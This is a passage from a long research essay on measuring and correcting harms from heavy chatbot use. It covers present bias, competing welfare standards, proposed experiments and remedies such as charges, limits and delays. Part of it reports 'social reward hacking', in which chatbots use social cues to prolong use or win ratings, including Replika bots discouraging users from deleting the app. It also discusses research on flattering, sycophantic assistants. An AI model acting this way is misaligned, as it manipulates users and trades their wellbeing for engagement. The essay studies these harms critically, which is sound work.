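| Present bias | Changes little, because users already know | Users aware of their bias accept it | Too low, unless users are fully aware | The temptation returns with the chatbot | Lost sleep and time; lost skill when learners know the cost |
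| Mistaken belief | Changes what users choose | Users see no need for it | About right | The belief lasts until something corrects it | Poor decisions after flattery; unwarranted confidence; delusional belief |
| Changed preferences | Changes little | Users might accept it early on but not later | Right for next week, often wrong for next year | New preferences persist, though habits may fade | Weakened relationships; dependence |
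| Contented choice | Changes little, because users have already weighed the harm | Users decline it | About right | Users return because they want to | Dependence that a lonely user knowingly accepts |
| Collective pressure | Raises support for general rules more than it lowers use | Users decline it unless others face it too | About right | Users return if others are still using it | Lost skill at school and at work |

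## Who decides what is good for the user?

Even if researchers ran these tests on the person who chats until one in the morning and found that present bias was the cause, they would not have shown that the late night was a mistake. In the earlier example, with 8 units of benefit and 10 of tiredness, the person lost 2 units by their ten o'clock weights but gained 1 by their midnight weights. Anyone who calls this a harm is choosing the ten o'clock weights over the midnight ones.

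### The case for the planning self

Most economists who study present bias judge welfare from the planner's point of view. They set β to 1 and add up the person's wellbeing over time, which they call long-run utility. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) makes clear that economists are choosing a criterion when they take long-run utility as the standard and treat episodes dominated by short-run utility as mistakes.

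Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, illustrated the appeal of this standard with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg and begs his sailors not to sear the wound with a hot iron. His plea is clear and he understands the danger of leaving the wound untreated, but they hold him down anyway, and he later bears them no grudge. Similarly, if a friend asks us in advance to stop them driving drunk, we usually feel bound by that request and not by what they say after six drinks, because we will have to explain ourselves to the sober friend the next day.

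A user may plan at ten o'clock to stop talking to a chatbot by midnight, want to continue when midnight comes, and wish at seven the next morning that they had stopped. They are also calmer when they make the plan. But Schelling admitted that he was biased because he wrote only when awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented".

### Is there one true set of preferences?

The planner's authority is harder to defend if people have no consistent preferences for a plan to reflect. Economists who write about "nudges", changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open, disagree about whether people have such preferences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of case, one of which is a self-control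 problem.

In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, Sugden (2017) replies that people's own judgement often gives no fixed answer. One of Sunstein's examples is Thomas, who wants an operation if his doctor stresses the benefits and refuses it if the doctor stresses the risks. Either way, Thomas thinks he has chosen well, at least until he reads a website with the opposite emphasis. Many economists assume that errors hide a consistent set of preferences beneath such reversals, an idea Sugden calls "psychologically ungrounded".

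Sugden accepts that the test makes sense for people who acknowledge a self-control problem, but doubts that there are many of them. His example is a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, where customers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if each account belonged to a different person, under 6% of users would have locked themselves out in a year. However, fully naive gamblers would never press the button. And in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 78% of the people offered time limits were still using them at the end, so demand for self-restraint depends heavily on the form in which it is offered.

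Sugden would judge by opportunity rather than by preferences. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, he defends this standard against the objection that people may want to develop themselves by restricting their own future options, replying that such wishes are less common than his critic suggests.

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, accept for the sake of argument that true preferences exist, but ask why they should be the ones the planner picks. Suppose a person discounts by a factor of 0.9 between any two future years, but by 0.8 between this year and next. Using either factor throughout would make this person consistent. If the discount curve is a true hyperbola, there are infinitely many factors to choose from.

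The planner also isn't always better informed. Rizzo and Whitman quote Daniel Read on a dieter who promises not to eat tiramisu and then does. This may be weakness, or the dieter may have realised only at the table how appealing it is. People can also come to regret following the planner. In studies by Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan, people's guilt about indulging themselves faded over time, while their regret about missed pleasures grew.

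These objections matter more for some harms than for others. Someone who has often stayed up late knows at ten o'clock roughly what they would gain and lose by doing it again. But a person who decides at lunchtime to give up a companion chatbot may have forgotten how loneliness feels at one in the morning.

### The claim of the self in the moment

In *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation*, Cowen (1991) argues that the planner can do harm too. He divides a person into a "rule-oriented" self and an "impulsive" self, and thinks that either can harm the other, much as one person can harm another. His extreme example of the rule-oriented self is Immanuel Kant, who regulated his meals, study and evening walk to the minute. Cowen adds that impulsive selves may be irresponsible but are also "responsible for much of the fun we have".

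On this view, comfort at one in the morning has real value. Long-run utility counts both that comfort and the later tiredness at full weight. Cowen's objection is therefore strongest where the planner underestimates the comfort.

Cowen also shows that impulsive people can make commitments, so a binding choice is not necessarily a calm one. During the Second World War, some Americans who heard radio appeals for war bonds telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. A user who buys a year's subscription to a companion app at one in the morning may be doing the same.

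### Could an outsider know better?

Rizzo and Whitman argue that even if everybody agreed on the standard, a policymaker would lack the knowledge to apply it. The policymaker would need to know how biased each person is, what that person already does about it, and whether outside help would weaken those efforts. As a hint of the difficulty, Rizzo and Whitman cite a study by Joel Waldfogel in which people got 10–18% more value per dollar from things they had bought themselves than from gifts. Although the givers were friends and relatives, only partners and possibly grandparents chose as well as the recipients did.

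Small errors in estimating β can matter a great deal. In one simulation, access to a tax-deferred pension plan is worth 71% of a year's consumption to a 20-year-old with a β of 0.85, and 99% to one with a β of 0.8. The pooled estimate of β for non-monetary rewards is uncertain by much more than this 0.05 difference.

One reply is that outsiders need only make better decisions than the people they are helping. *Expert Paternalism* argues that experts do so even when they and laypeople have similar biases. Sunstein has also argued that behavioural policy can overcome the knowledge problem, but Rizzo and Whitman dispute this in *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*.

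In their 2009 article, Rizzo and Whitman suggest learning about people's preferences by offering them more self-control techniques and seeing which they choose. They trust these choices more than what people say, because people can say "I want to save more" without acting on it. The method would work for chatbots too, but it would miss naive users, who may need help most.

### Judging only where choices agree

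In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel tried to measure welfare without deciding which preferences are the true ones. Their criterion counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the two extra hours are worth 6 or 12, the person makes the same choice at ten o'clock and at midnight, so the criterion can rank the options. If they are worth 8, the two choices conflict, and neither option is better by this criterion.

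The method therefore does not determine which choice is better for any benefit between 7 and 10, the same range in which present bias makes this person break their plan. Asking them in advance which choice should count does not help because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, their answer would be another choice made in advance, so it cannot show that such choices deserve priority.

Researchers can exclude a choice if the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking the wrong way, but this doesn't show that they wanted to be hit by a car. A user who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion has also misunderstood the options. Under this approach, it is easier to show that flattery harmed someone who believed it than that a late night harmed someone who knew the consequences.

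Another common standard treats a person as a series of selves, and counts a change as an improvement only if at least one self gains and none loses. This standard also cannot settle the midnight case, in which one self gains at another's expense. Long-run utility always gives an answer, but *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) shows that it can rank two plans as equal even though one self prefers the second and none prefers the first. Economists have not settled the matter. Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, writes that he no longer fully agrees with his earlier positions, and that the field can look like "a bit of free for all".

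### A lonely user's year

In January, a man who lives alone starts talking to a companion chatbot every evening, and he feels better each time. He means to keep ringing a friend every week, but most weeks he puts it off and talks to the chatbot instead. By December he rings a friend about once a month. When his sister asks about the chatbot, he says it was worth it.

| Standard | Verdict on the year | If the year changed his values |
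|---|---|---|
| The plan he made in January | A loss, because he meant to keep up his friendships | Still a loss, by values he no longer holds |
| Comfort in the moment | A gain on each evening | Still a gain, because the comfort was real |
| No self may lose | No verdict, because the evenings went well but the January planner lost out | No verdict |
| Choices that agree | No verdict, because his plans and actions conflicted | No verdict, unless he misunderstood what he was choosing |
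| Opportunity | No loss if he was free to choose differently throughout | A possible loss if he now has fewer friends to ring |
| His judgement in December | A gain | Weak evidence of a gain |

Suppose his values shifted as in the earlier example of Friday evenings. In January he valued an evening with a friend at 10 and one with the chatbot at 6, but by December he valued them at 7 and 8. If the chatbot replaced 40 evenings with friends that year, he lost 160 units by January's values and gained 40 by December's. He may have been equally calm and thoughtful on both dates, so the usual argument for trusting the planning self gives no reason to favour his January planning self over his December one, or the reverse.

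His approval in December would be more convincing if it did not depend on how he had spent the year. After a year of seeing friends, he might have been just as sure that the year had been worth it. If so, he is like Thomas, who approves of whichever decision his doctor steers him towards, and we cannot use his approval in December to judge which year was better.

The fact that a chatbot changed a user's values is not enough reason to ignore his approval of it. Friends change people's values too, and we don't normally dismiss somebody's gratitude for a friendship on those grounds. It matters how the change came about. There is little reason to overrule him if he gradually found that he liked quiet evenings, but there would be if the chatbot had kept hinting that his friends did not care about him. One test is to tell him how the chatbot influenced him and see whether he still approves.

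### A company that claims to know best

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that designers of AI systems cannot avoid these questions. By "socioaffective alignment" they mean making a system serve people's goals while accounting for how a relationship with it can change those goals. The first dilemma they raise is how an AI should weigh satisfying a user's immediate preferences against challenging them for the user's long-term benefit.

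"Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" uses the term "social reward hacking" for cases where an AI uses social cues to shape what people want and perceive, in a way that puts longer conversations or better ratings over their long-term wellbeing. Training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. The paper's examples include Replika chatbots that tried to dissuade users from deleting the app.

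Kirk and colleagues judge wellbeing partly by three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (feeling connected to others). By this standard, the lonely man's year might have been bad for him even if he had planned it in January and approved of it in December. The chatbot may have met some of his need for connection, but they give no formula for weighing that against the friends he lost.

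An assistant could help by being slightly harder to use, so that people keep their skills, or by giving reasons to change a habit if the user wants them. Kirk and colleagues also discuss proposals for assistants to act as "custodians of the self". They warn that people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and that it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence.

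A custodian of this kind would give its maker a great deal of power. Rizzo and Whitman's objection that planners lack personal knowledge is weaker against a company that holds a year of somebody's private conversations. But those conversations are a biased sample, because they cover only the times when the user is chatting. Schelling worried that the self in bed goes unrepresented, and this sample similarly leaves out the self who is out with friends.

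The company also has money at stake. If it can claim to serve a user's deeper interests, it can interpret heavy use as proof of need and an attempt to cancel as a passing impulse. Some economic models treat the company's view as correct. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) avoids choosing between a borrower's selves, but where borrowers hold mistaken beliefs, it measures their welfare using the lenders' beliefs, which it assumes are right. That assumption is convenient in a model, but it would be dangerous for a real company to judge its own customers' welfare this way.

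A company can avoid most of this difficulty by enforcing limits that users set themselves, which does not require a theory of their true interests. It would still have to decide what to do when a user who set a limit at ten o'clock asks at midnight to remove it. Schelling asked whether we must keep a promise to restrain somebody who later releases us from it, and thought the answer was easy in some cases and not in others.

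### Children and teenagers

Most of these arguments concern adults, whose plans and later judgements deserve some deference. A ten-year-old may have no settled view of what friendship is worth, and can hardly foresee the effects of a year with a companion chatbot. Bernheim and Rangel, who are generally reluctant to overrule people's choices, accept that we might treat young children's decisions as unreliable. They suggest substituting the choices of similar people with sounder judgement, but it is unclear whose choices could stand in for a child's, since adults have different needs.

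Later approval is also weaker evidence when the user was a child. The lonely man had adult values in January that we can compare with his values in December. Someone who says at 20 that a chatbot was good for them at 12 had no adult values before using it, and the chatbot may have helped form the person now judging it.

The case for letting somebody else decide is therefore much stronger for children, but the people who decide can be wrong. As the research on homework showed, parents may pay for AI partly because other families use it. The child's comfort still counts, since a lonely 13-year-old's relief is as real as an adult's. The case for overruling young people also weakens as they grow up. A 16-year-old who asks for a limit on their own use has acknowledged a self-control problem, and there is little reason to take that request less seriously than an adult's.

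## How could the long-run harm be measured?

Researchers can start measuring before anyone decides whose judgement should count. They can record what people planned, what they did and how things turned out, and let readers apply the standard they prefer. No study has yet done all of this for chatbots, but several have tried parts of it.

The study that comes closest to measuring the long-run harm paid people to stop using AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned about half to abstain for two weeks and the rest to abstain for one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Even so,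 loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also saw other people in person more often. Some of them said they had asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI.

People may overlook this loss. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe, for example, may not notice that they have missed a chat with their mother. But the experiment did not compare people's use with what they had planned, so it cannot show that they do overlook it. Some may have known that they were seeing less of other people and thought the time saved was worth it.

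A study with five parts could fill this gap. The design is a proposal, though researchers have run versions of some parts with chatbots:

| Part | What it isolates | Run with chatbots by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of one's own use | Naivety | Partly: Yu and colleagues compared forecasts with use, but in different people |
| A temporary payment to use less | Habit, and how use responds to a price | Partly: Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop completely |
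| Self-set time limits | Self-control problems that people know they have | Apparently not |
| Information about known effects | Mistaken beliefs | Partly: one experiment tested general warning labels |
| Choosing a style in advance, then again on the day | Present bias towards flattery | No: Ibrahim and colleagues offered only an immediate choice |

### From forecasts to facts

Each week, participants would say how much time they want to spend with chatbots and how much they expect to spend. Suppose somebody wants to spend 30 minutes a day, expects to spend 40 and actually spends 55. The 25 minutes beyond what the person wanted suggest a self-control problem. The person foresaw 10 of those minutes, and the other 15 suggest naivety about the problem. A busy week at work could produce the same gap in one person, but it should not do so in most people week after week.

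Yu and colleagues put their questions to separate groups of people because stating a forecast can change what a person does next. Researchers could measure that effect in a new study by asking only a random half of the participants for forecasts. They should also ask people to predict how using an assistant less would affect them. If people expected no change in their loneliness and it then fell when they cut back, they had probably been overlooking a harm.

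As in the phone experiment, a random group would earn money for each hour they cut from their use. Goodman (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, used a similar design, paying some people $4 an hour to use Instagram less and others the same to use Facebook less. A chatbot study would have to pay for cuts in total use across all assistants, because people could otherwise earn the money by switching assistants.

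A study of long-run harm would also need usage logs, because self-reports can suggest a change of habit that doesn't show up in the logs. Two weeks after the experiment by Zhao and colleagues ended, people who had abstained from AI for two weeks reported using it much less than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ detectably in messages, sessions or time spent.

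Another random group could set their own time limits, starting the next day. In the phone experiment, Allcott and colleagues varied how long people had to wait to override a limit. The same variation would be useful here because somebody who reaches a limit halfway through a work task has a good reason to continue. A two-minute wait would hardly deter them, but it might end an idle conversation.

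Chatbot limits are hard to enforce. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. They would not have known if a participant used an assistant other than ChatGPT on their phone, unless the participant admitted it.

The information group would learn about specific effects, such as how much copying a chatbot's answers lowers later test scores. If they then planned to use the chatbot less, they had been mistaken about its effects. If they had already planned to use it less and kept breaking the plan, ignorance was not the main problem. Experience with AI is a poor substitute for this information. Yu and colleagues found that people who had just done two simple tasks with AI became more mistaken about how much time it saves. They chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% among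 people who had worked alone.

### Choosing tomorrow's assistant today

The style test would build on the earlier design, in which people choose a candid or an affirming assistant on Monday for Tuesday's conversation and can switch on Tuesday. Participants would first try both assistants without labels, because some might choose "candid" just to sound sensible. A random tenth of participants would get the assistant they chose on Monday, and the rest would get the one they chose on Tuesday, so either choice could determine which assistant they used.

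Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people choose the candid assistant on Monday and 400 choose the affirming one. On Tuesday, 150 of the 600 switch to the affirming assistant and 40 of the 400 switch to the candid one. The switching rates, 25% and 10%, matter more than the counts, because if everybody switched 10% of the time, 60 people would leave the candid assistant and only 40 the affirming one, even with no present bias.

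People might also switch because they had a bad day or because their tastes had changed. To check this, the researchers would also ask people on Tuesday to choose an assistant for Wednesday. Someone with present bias would choose the affirming assistant for Tuesday and the candid one for Wednesday, while someone who had come to prefer affirmation would choose the affirming assistant for both days.

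Repeating the test is hard because each conversation can affect the next choice. Shi and colleagues found that five minutes with a human or an AI changed which one people would choose next time. The first pair of choices is therefore the least affected by earlier conversations, and in later rounds the researchers would have to randomise which assistant people had used before.

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a similar test with home grocery deliveries and found that people's advance choices often differed from their immediate ones. About half committed themselves to their advance choices when given the option, but those whose choices were most inconsistent were less likely to do so. A chatbot study could include an option to make Monday's choice binding, but it should measure present bias by how people switch, not by how many take the option.

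The test cannot detect harm to people who mistake flattery for good advice. To detect that harm, researchers have to look at what happens after the conversation.

### What to measure besides ratings

Researchers would measure lost skill by testing participants without AI at the start and end of the study, and again some months later. Participants should know that the tests are coming and earn money for good scores, because otherwise they have little reason to try.

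Loneliness and friendship are harder to measure, since most of the evidence comes from users themselves. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and those who had may have looked for signs that the sacrifice helped. Friends who do not know which group a participant is in could report how often the two of them talk and how the participant seems. Participants should name these friends at the start, because at the end they would leave out friendships that had lapsed.

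Sleep is simpler. A wristband can record it, and the time of the last message at night gives a rough check.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, asked people whether they regretted sharing information or regretted their decisions during the study. Neither of the two forms of personalisation made a detectable difference, but regret can take longer to appear. A decision to leave a job, for example, may take months to go wrong. Participants in a longer study could record important decisions as they make them, then say three and six months later whether they would decide the same way again. They should also record opportunities they turned down, because a candid assistant could cause regret by talking people out of something good.

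### Asking again after six weeks

Users can give lower immediate ratings to an assistant that is more accurate and no less useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people discussed policy questions or improved their emails with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. On a truthfulness test in which a simulated user kept challenging the answers, that version was 81.9% accurate and the ordinary version was 59.6% accurate. Participants rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying, although the quality of their final emails did not differ detectably.

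A delayed rating asks the same person about the same conversation once some of its consequences are known. With invented scores out of 100, the results might look like this:

| | Straight after | Six weeks later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming assistant | 80 | 66 | −14 |
| Candid assistant | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| Advantage of the affirming assistant | +10 | −8 | −18 |

A company would choose the affirming assistant if it had only the immediate ratings, but the candid one if it had the delayed ratings. The 18-point change in the gap between their scores is the useful measure, because if people just became less enthusiastic about old conversations, both scores would fall and the gap would stay about the same.

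No chatbot trial seems to have collected ratings in quite this way. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings over a month, but each rating was of a new conversation. The warm models' appeal may therefore have faded just because the novelty wore off, even if none of the conversations had any later effect.

Delayed ratings can detect only the harms that people come to recognise and blame on the chatbot. Somebody who followed bad advice and lost a friend may blame the friend, and somebody who still holds a false belief may be grateful to the chatbot that encouraged it. Researchers need tests and friends' reports to detect such harms.

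### Turning the harm into money

To compare harms, or to set one against the price of a remedy, researchers need to express them in money. Suppose that each late-night conversation does $4 of harm to the next day. The uncounted cost per use is (1 − β) × $4, and the excess uses are those that the person would have rejected in advance. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit:

Loss to the planning self ≤ uncounted cost per use × number of excess uses

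As with the phone apps, the actual loss is about half as much if the benefits of the excess uses are evenly spread.

The table uses this halved figure. The values of β are the pooled estimate for non-monetary rewards and the two ends of its confidence interval. In the third column, an experiment with self-set limits has found two excess conversations a week. In the last two columns there was no such experiment, so researchers infer the excess from β by assuming that each extra dollar of cost per conversation would reduce use by two conversations a week. The payment experiment could supply that figure.

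| β | Uncounted cost per use | Yearly loss, excess measured | Excess uses a week, inferred | Yearly loss, excess inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.643 | $1.43 | $74 | 2.9 | $106 |
| 0.75 | $1.00 | $52 | 2.0 | $52 |
| 0.857 | $0.57 | $30 | 1.1 | $17 |

The highest estimate of the excess is 2.5 times the lowest when researchers measure it directly, but six times the lowest when they infer it, because the uncertainty about β then counts twice. This is a strong reason to run an experiment with usage limits instead of taking β from studies of food or effort.

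If people do not know about a harm, β is the wrong number to use and the uncounted cost is the full $4. The $4 may be the least reliable figure in the calculation. Researchers can value an hour of lost work by the person's wage, but a friendship has no market price, so it is better to report effects on friendships and loneliness in their own units as well as in dollars.

### How many people would it take?

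Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two equal groups needs roughly this many people in each:

15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group, one of 0.1 about 1,570 and one of 0.05 about 6,300. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

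Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3, but loneliness fell by 0.10. With about 250 people per group finishing the experiment, a simple comparison of final scores would have had about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small. Surveying people repeatedly improved that chance, but the result still needs a larger replication, because small studies that detect small effects tend to exaggerate them.

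Researchers can recruit fewer people if they adjust for starting scores. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, the adjustment roughly halves the number of people needed. Researchers can also assign payments and limits independently, as Allcott and colleagues did, so that each person helps to test both.

Even so, detecting an effect of 0.05 could require thousands of people per group. Without any savings, paying 12,600 participants at the rates Zhao and colleagues used would cost about $820,000. Any one person would struggle to notice an effect of this size, but it could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

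A chatbot company could run such a study far more cheaply by changing the assistant's style for a random set of users and surveying them weeks later. If 5% replied, it would have to invite about 250,000 people, and those who replied might differ from those who did not. OpenAI has cooperated with researchers before. It gave Shi and colleagues access to conversation data for their month-long study, and MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a project that linked users' survey answers to features of their conversations. Since the company would have a stake in the result, outside researchers should register in advance which outcomes they will measure and be free to publish whatever they find.

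### Logs, questionnaires and benchmarks

Companies already have millions of conversations, and it would be much easier to have an AI model search them for harm. Sharma and colleagues did this with Claude, but to protect privacy they had to examine each conversation on its own. They therefore missed any regret that a user expressed to a friend, or in another conversation a month later.

Shen and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and still could not stop. A company that examined each account separately would count several customers leaving and several joining, instead of one person relapsing.

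Searching for rare harms also produces many false alarms. Suppose that 76 in every 100,000 conversations are seriously harmful, and that a classifier finds all of them but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones. For every 100,000 conversations, it would flag the 76 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

Trends are hard to interpret too. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe risks became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was because of changes in Claude, in who gave feedback or in how much people trusted AI.

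Researchers can use addiction questionnaires to ask people directly about their dependence, but it is unclear what the scores mean. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of 290 young adults agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, yet they did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. The signs of dependence that participants named, such as constant use, could also describe a contented user. The questionnaires draw heavily on research into clinical addiction and may miss people who are losing the ability to work alone. They are more useful for tracking changes in the same people over time than for counting how many people are addicted.

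Benchmarks measure a model's behaviour, often by having a simulated user push back over several turns. The results depend heavily on what the benchmark counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that one benchmark ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model tested and another ranked it the least. One tested whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, and the other looked at how they respond to people seeking personal advice. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with factual errors, but only one covered subtler deference, such as lowering standards to suit the user's supposed ability.

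A high score on a benchmark does not show that anybody is worse off. The versions that Naveed and Fain tested differed greatly on benchmarks but did not differ detectably in how often they changed people's opinions. In the proposed study, benchmarks would be used only to check that the candid assistant was more candid.

Economists often value a free product by asking how much money people would want to give it up. This counts any temptation people feel when they answer as a benefit, and leaves out later harms that they overlook. Allcott and colleagues warn in their plan for the phone experiment that such figures may therefore overstate the benefits of digital products. Asking about two start dates would help. If somebody wants $40 to give up a chatbot for a week starting tonight but only $30 for a week starting next month, paid on the same day either way, the $10 difference may reflect temptation,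 though people may also want more money for giving it up at short notice.

### Dropout, updates and ethics

People who leave a study can distort its results. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9% of the two-week group finished but only 74.3% of the control group did, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. If the extra people who left the control group were less lonely, giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was. This could explain the whole effect of 0.10 standard deviations only if those people ended up about 0.74 standard deviations less lonely than the people who stayed. A difference that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the effect.

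Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by running two surveys before the experiment began, which gave unreliable participants time to leave. They then warned the rest that dropping out later could "really damage the entire study" and offered them a last chance to withdraw. A chatbot study could do the same, and should pay every group equally for finishing.

A company may also update its assistant during a six-month study. If all the groups take part at the same time, the comparison stays fair, but it becomes less clear which model the result applies to. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running an open model themselves, though it was much smaller than the leading ones. Shi and colleagues ran the same experiment with GPT-4o and then with Claude Opus 4.6. Repeating an experiment with a second model gives a better idea of whether the result will hold for the next one.

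Researchers should not give people a product they expect to do serious harm. They can largely avoid this problem by recruiting people who already use chatbots and paying some of them to use chatbots less, because nobody then has to use a chatbot more than they otherwise would. But losing a chatbot can hurt someone who relies on it for support, so participants must be able to withdraw at any time without losing the money they have earned.

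The style test raises a harder problem, because some people would bring real decisions to an assistant that flatters them. The researchers could make the assistant no more flattering than products already on the market, exclude medical and legal decisions, and appoint an independent monitor with the power to stop the study. They should give everybody a basic warning about flattery, and test only whether more specific information helps. Afterwards, anybody who used the flattering assistant should get a candid second opinion while there is still time to change their mind.

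## What could correct the problem, and what would it cost?

If a study like this found that people leave out part of the harm from late-night conversations, the textbook remedy would be a charge that puts the missing part back. In the midnight example, a person with a β of 0.7 counts only 7 of the 10 units of harm from tiredness. A charge of 3 brings the total they count up to 10, so they stay up only when the conversation is worth more than the harm. Haavio and Kotakorpi (2009), in *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes*, derive the general rule:

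Ideal charge = (1 − β) × δ × harm

This assumes that the person feels the charge at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, assume instead that people feel a payment later, because it leaves them less money for other things. People then discount the charge too, so it has to be larger. Their ideal charge is (1 − β)/β times the sum of the price and the harm, or about 4.3 here if the chatbot is otherwise free.

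### One charge for two users

No government can set a separate charge for each person's β. Suppose one user has a β of 0.7, another has a β of 1, and both face the same charge, which they feel immediately. The benefit of staying up is spread evenly from 0 to 20 over 200 evenings, so there are ten evenings for each unit of benefit. With no charge, the biased user stays up on 30 evenings when the planning self would have gone to bed, and the unbiased user makes no mistakes.

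| Charge | Gain to the biased user | Loss to the unbiased user | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.75 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 | 33.75 | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

The table leaves out the payments because the government is assumed to return the money. A small charge first deters the biased user from the most damaging evenings, those worth just over 7. It deters the unbiased user from evenings worth just over 10, so that user loses little by skipping them. The full charge of 3 corrects the biased user completely, but the unbiased user then loses as much as the biased user gains.

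If the government shares the revenue equally, both users can end up better off. At a charge of 1.5, the biased user stays up on 115 evenings and the unbiased one on 85, so the biased user pays the unbiased one a net 22.5 units, and each ends up 11.25 better off. This does not always happen. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's version, with benefits spread evenly, a small tax helps both groups on average if β is larger than the share of people who are unbiased. Otherwise the biased group can lose more in tax than it gains in self-control.

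In the example, the best single charge is 1.5, the average of the two users' uncounted costs, 3 and 0. Haavio and Kotakorpi show that the charge should be above the average if biased people respond more strongly to prices than others do, and they think this is usual. But O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that if addiction makes the biased group insensitive to price, a subsidy could conceivably be better than a tax.

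A charge per message would be a crude way to apply this to chatbots. If chatbots were as tempting as the phone apps and carried the same charge of $1.09 an hour, someone who sent 30 messages an hour would pay just under 4 cents a message. The charge would be the same for a recipe, a homework answer and a late-night role-play, although the recipe probably does no later harm. People might skip useful follow-ups, such as asking for a source. A tutor that makes students do the work ought to receive a subsidy instead. The harm from flattery also has little to do with the number of messages, since one reply can be enough to start a family feud.

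O'Donoghue and Rabin also suggest a high charge that anybody can avoid by buying a one-cent licence in advance. Somebody who expects a late conversation to be worthwhile buys the licence at lunchtime. A sophisticated person who would rather sleep does not buy it, so that the charge will deter them from staying up. A naive person expects to be asleep and does not buy it either, so the charge also deters people who do not know that they have a problem.

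The licence works this well only if people know at lunchtime how much they will value using the assistant that evening. If they are unsure, many will buy the licence just in case. Someone with projection bias may buy it because they are lonely at lunchtime, and having it may then lead them to stay up late.

### Limits, delays and reminders

A default time limit uses the same idea without a tax. The limit applies unless the user removes it in advance, so it also covers people who would never have set one. Most people in the phone experiment set limits, but surveys had guided them through it. Allcott and colleagues say people rarely use the tools already built into phones and platforms, partly because these are buried in settings menus. They suggest lawmakers could require regular prompts to set limits, or default limits that users can change.

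Bao used the estimates from the one-minute drama to simulate several remedies, assuming that viewers are naive:

| Change | Gain per viewer | Lost profit per viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Default time limit that is slightly annoying to remove (a nuisance worth 10 cents) | $0.09 | $0.78 |
| Default time limit that is more annoying to remove (50 cents) | $0.31 | $1.45 |
| One-minute break at each purchase | $0.05 | $0.23 |
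| Five-minute break at each purchase | $0.18 | $0.71 |
| No $4.99 package | $0.46 | $1.31 |

In every case the company loses more than twice what viewers gain, so it is unlikely to make these changes voluntarily. The viewers' gains already take into account the money they save, so the combined total falls. This implies that the remedies also prevent some viewing that people value. These results come from simulations of one drama, and nobody has tested the same changes on a chatbot.

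A delay can work because it moves the reward out of the present. Suppose the chatbot makes the user wait at midnight before continuing. If the wait is long enough, the conversation is also in the future, so the user discounts its benefit of 8 by the same β as the harm. They then compare a benefit of 5.6 with a harm of 7 and go to bed. Similarly, a chess program could wait a few minutes after a player asks for the best move before showing it.

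The length of wait needed depends on how quickly temptation fades. Allcott and colleagues are now comparing waits of two, five and 20 minutes in their phone experiment. Bao's estimates of how long temptation lasts, 6.6 and 11.2 minutes, suggest two minutes would be too short for many people. Apple's and Google's built-in tools usually have no wait. But a long wait, or a cap that nobody can override, also stops someone with a deadline in the morning, and people may abandon a tool that does this. Any limit on a companion chatbot would need an exception for users in crisis.

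Break reminders are less disruptive but probably less effective. Present-biased users already know what they are being reminded of, and they can continue with one tap. There seems to be no published trial showing that break reminders shorten chatbot conversations.

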